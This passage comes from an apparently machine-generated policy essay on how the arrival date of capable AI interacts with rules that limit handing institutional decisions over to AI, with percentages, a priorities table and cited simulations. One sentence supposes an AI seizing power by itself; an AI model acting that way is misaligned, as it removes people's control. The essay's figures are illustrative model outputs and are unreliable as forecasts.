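| Always | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Early and Late disagree by 45 percentage points about how likely failure is if the rule never holds, but by less than five if it holds nine times in ten. Control over handoff therefore makes the date less important, but only to the extent that the rule holds. An official who says the date doesn't matter is in effect predicting that institutions will almost always resist pressure.

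The formula can also be used to compare slowing AI down with strengthening the rule. If the rule holds half the time, cutting the chance of early arrival from the pooled forecast of 25% to 15% lowers the chance of failure to 7.5%. Raising the rule's reliability from 50% to 70% instead would lower it by the same amount.

Modest measures to slow AI do less than that. If the 25% is spread evenly over the three years to the end of 2029, the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period would lower that figure by just under 3 percentage points. Making the rule hold 56% of the time instead of 50% would do as much good. A treaty that delayed AI by five years would do much more, because it would move the whole 2029 case past the date when safeguards are ready.

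### What the model leaves out

The date also affects how long the rule has to hold. If AI is capable in 2029, institutions have to wait four years for safeguards. A rule with a 50% chance of lasting that long has about a 16% chance of breaking each year. If AI arrived in 2027 instead, the wait would be six years, and at the same yearly risk the rule would break about 65% of the time. In the 2035 and 2045 cases, institutions don't have to wait. Early arrival is dangerous largely because institutions have to restrain themselves for longer after having less time to prepare.

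Bostrom's account of safety research is the best answer to this. If researchers learn fastest once they have the real system, an early arrival would also bring the safeguards forward. If the safeguards were ready in 2031, the rule would need to last only two years and would have about a 29% chance of breaking, lowering the overall chance of failure from 12.5% to about 7%. But this depends on companies using those two years for safety. It would also be unwise to count on early safeguards, because they could just as easily be late. If they were not ready until 2037, institutions that handed over one year after AI was capable would fail in the 2035 case too.

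Some harms can happen without a handoff. Bostrom mentions that systems just short of AGI could help people make new biological weapons, run vast swarms of drones or destabilise politics. A terrorist who uses AI for advice still makes every decision. Suppose arrival in 2029 brings a 10% chance of such a disaster, or of an AI seizing power by itself. Even if the waiting rule held perfectly, Early would then expect a 5% chance of disaster and Late 0.5%, and no rule about handoff would reduce either figure.

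The original claim can't be defended well against this objection, and its defenders would do better to narrow it. Handoff may well come first among the risks of losing control gradually, through decisions that institutions make themselves. But rules on handoff don't change the deadline for safeguards against misuse.

### How priorities would change

A planner who accepts the narrower claim would move some work up the list and leave other work where it was.

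| Work | If handoff comes first | How the date still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of what AI decides | More important | Very little, since they are useful now |
| Rights to appeal to a person | More important | Very little |
| Keeping staff able to work without AI | More important | Skills fade further the longer AI is in use |
| Legal limits on delegation | More important | They have to be in force before the pressure starts |
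| Alignment research and independent testing | Important either way | They decide whether safeguards are ready in time |
| Defences against misuse | No change | They have to be ready when the capability exists |
| Outreach to students, support for junior politicians | No change | Worth much more if AI comes late |

Audits are the most urgent, because nobody can enforce a limit on handoff without knowing how much has already happened. RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model is likely to affect human decision-making, much as developers already test whether models could help with cyberattacks. Boudreaux would track how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision it handles. An audit that starts this year will be more useful in 2029 than one that starts in 2028, because it will show a longer trend.

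Appeal rights may not be enough without people who are competent to hear the appeals. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated institutions that keep bypassing human judgement because it is slow. Without protection, their human capacity fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Ways of contesting decisions, combined with guaranteed attention for neglected problems, delayed this to 25 to 35 years but didn't prevent it. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose and aren't a forecast for any real government, but they illustrate how a safeguard can fail if it relies on skills that are disappearing.

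Sahoo proposes accepting some inefficiency on purpose. Institutions that work on long-term problems would have constitutionally protected budgets that a crisis could not use up, and people would have to deliberate on certain high-impact decisions themselves even if AI could do it faster. Such rules are easiest to defend where delay does little harm, and an army under attack would soon abandon them.

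Legal limits on delegation still take time to put in place. If a law takes three years to draft, pass and put into effect, a government that starts in January 2027 will have it in force at the end of 2029, just before institutions in the 2029 case would hand over. A government that starts two years later will be too late for that case, though in good time for the others. So even a government that prioritizes handoff over the date of arrival needs a forecast to decide when to begin.

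The value of other work depends on when AI arrives, however well institutions control handoff. Forethought's note on leverage gives the examples of outreach to school and university students and support for politicians in junior offices, both of which are worth much more if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027. Investing in the companies that now lead in AI is worth more if AI arrives early, because rivals have less time to overtake them.

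Alignment research and independent testing are valuable on either view. If they brought the safeguards forward from 2033 to 2030, even institutions that made the handoff one year after AI was capable would succeed in all three cases. Early warning of AI that rapidly improves itself is also valuable on either view. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this will happen, but they admit that they could be wrong and want governments to watch for it.

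How much a planner should prioritize handoff over the date of arrival depends on what the planner controls. A hospital, a court or a small country without AI companies can do almost nothing about the date but a good deal about its own reliance on AI, so it should start with audits and the skills of its staff. The United States and China could affect both. They would be mistaken to treat rules on handoff as a substitute for deciding how fast to build AI, because those rules are most likely to fail in their armed forces and leading companies.
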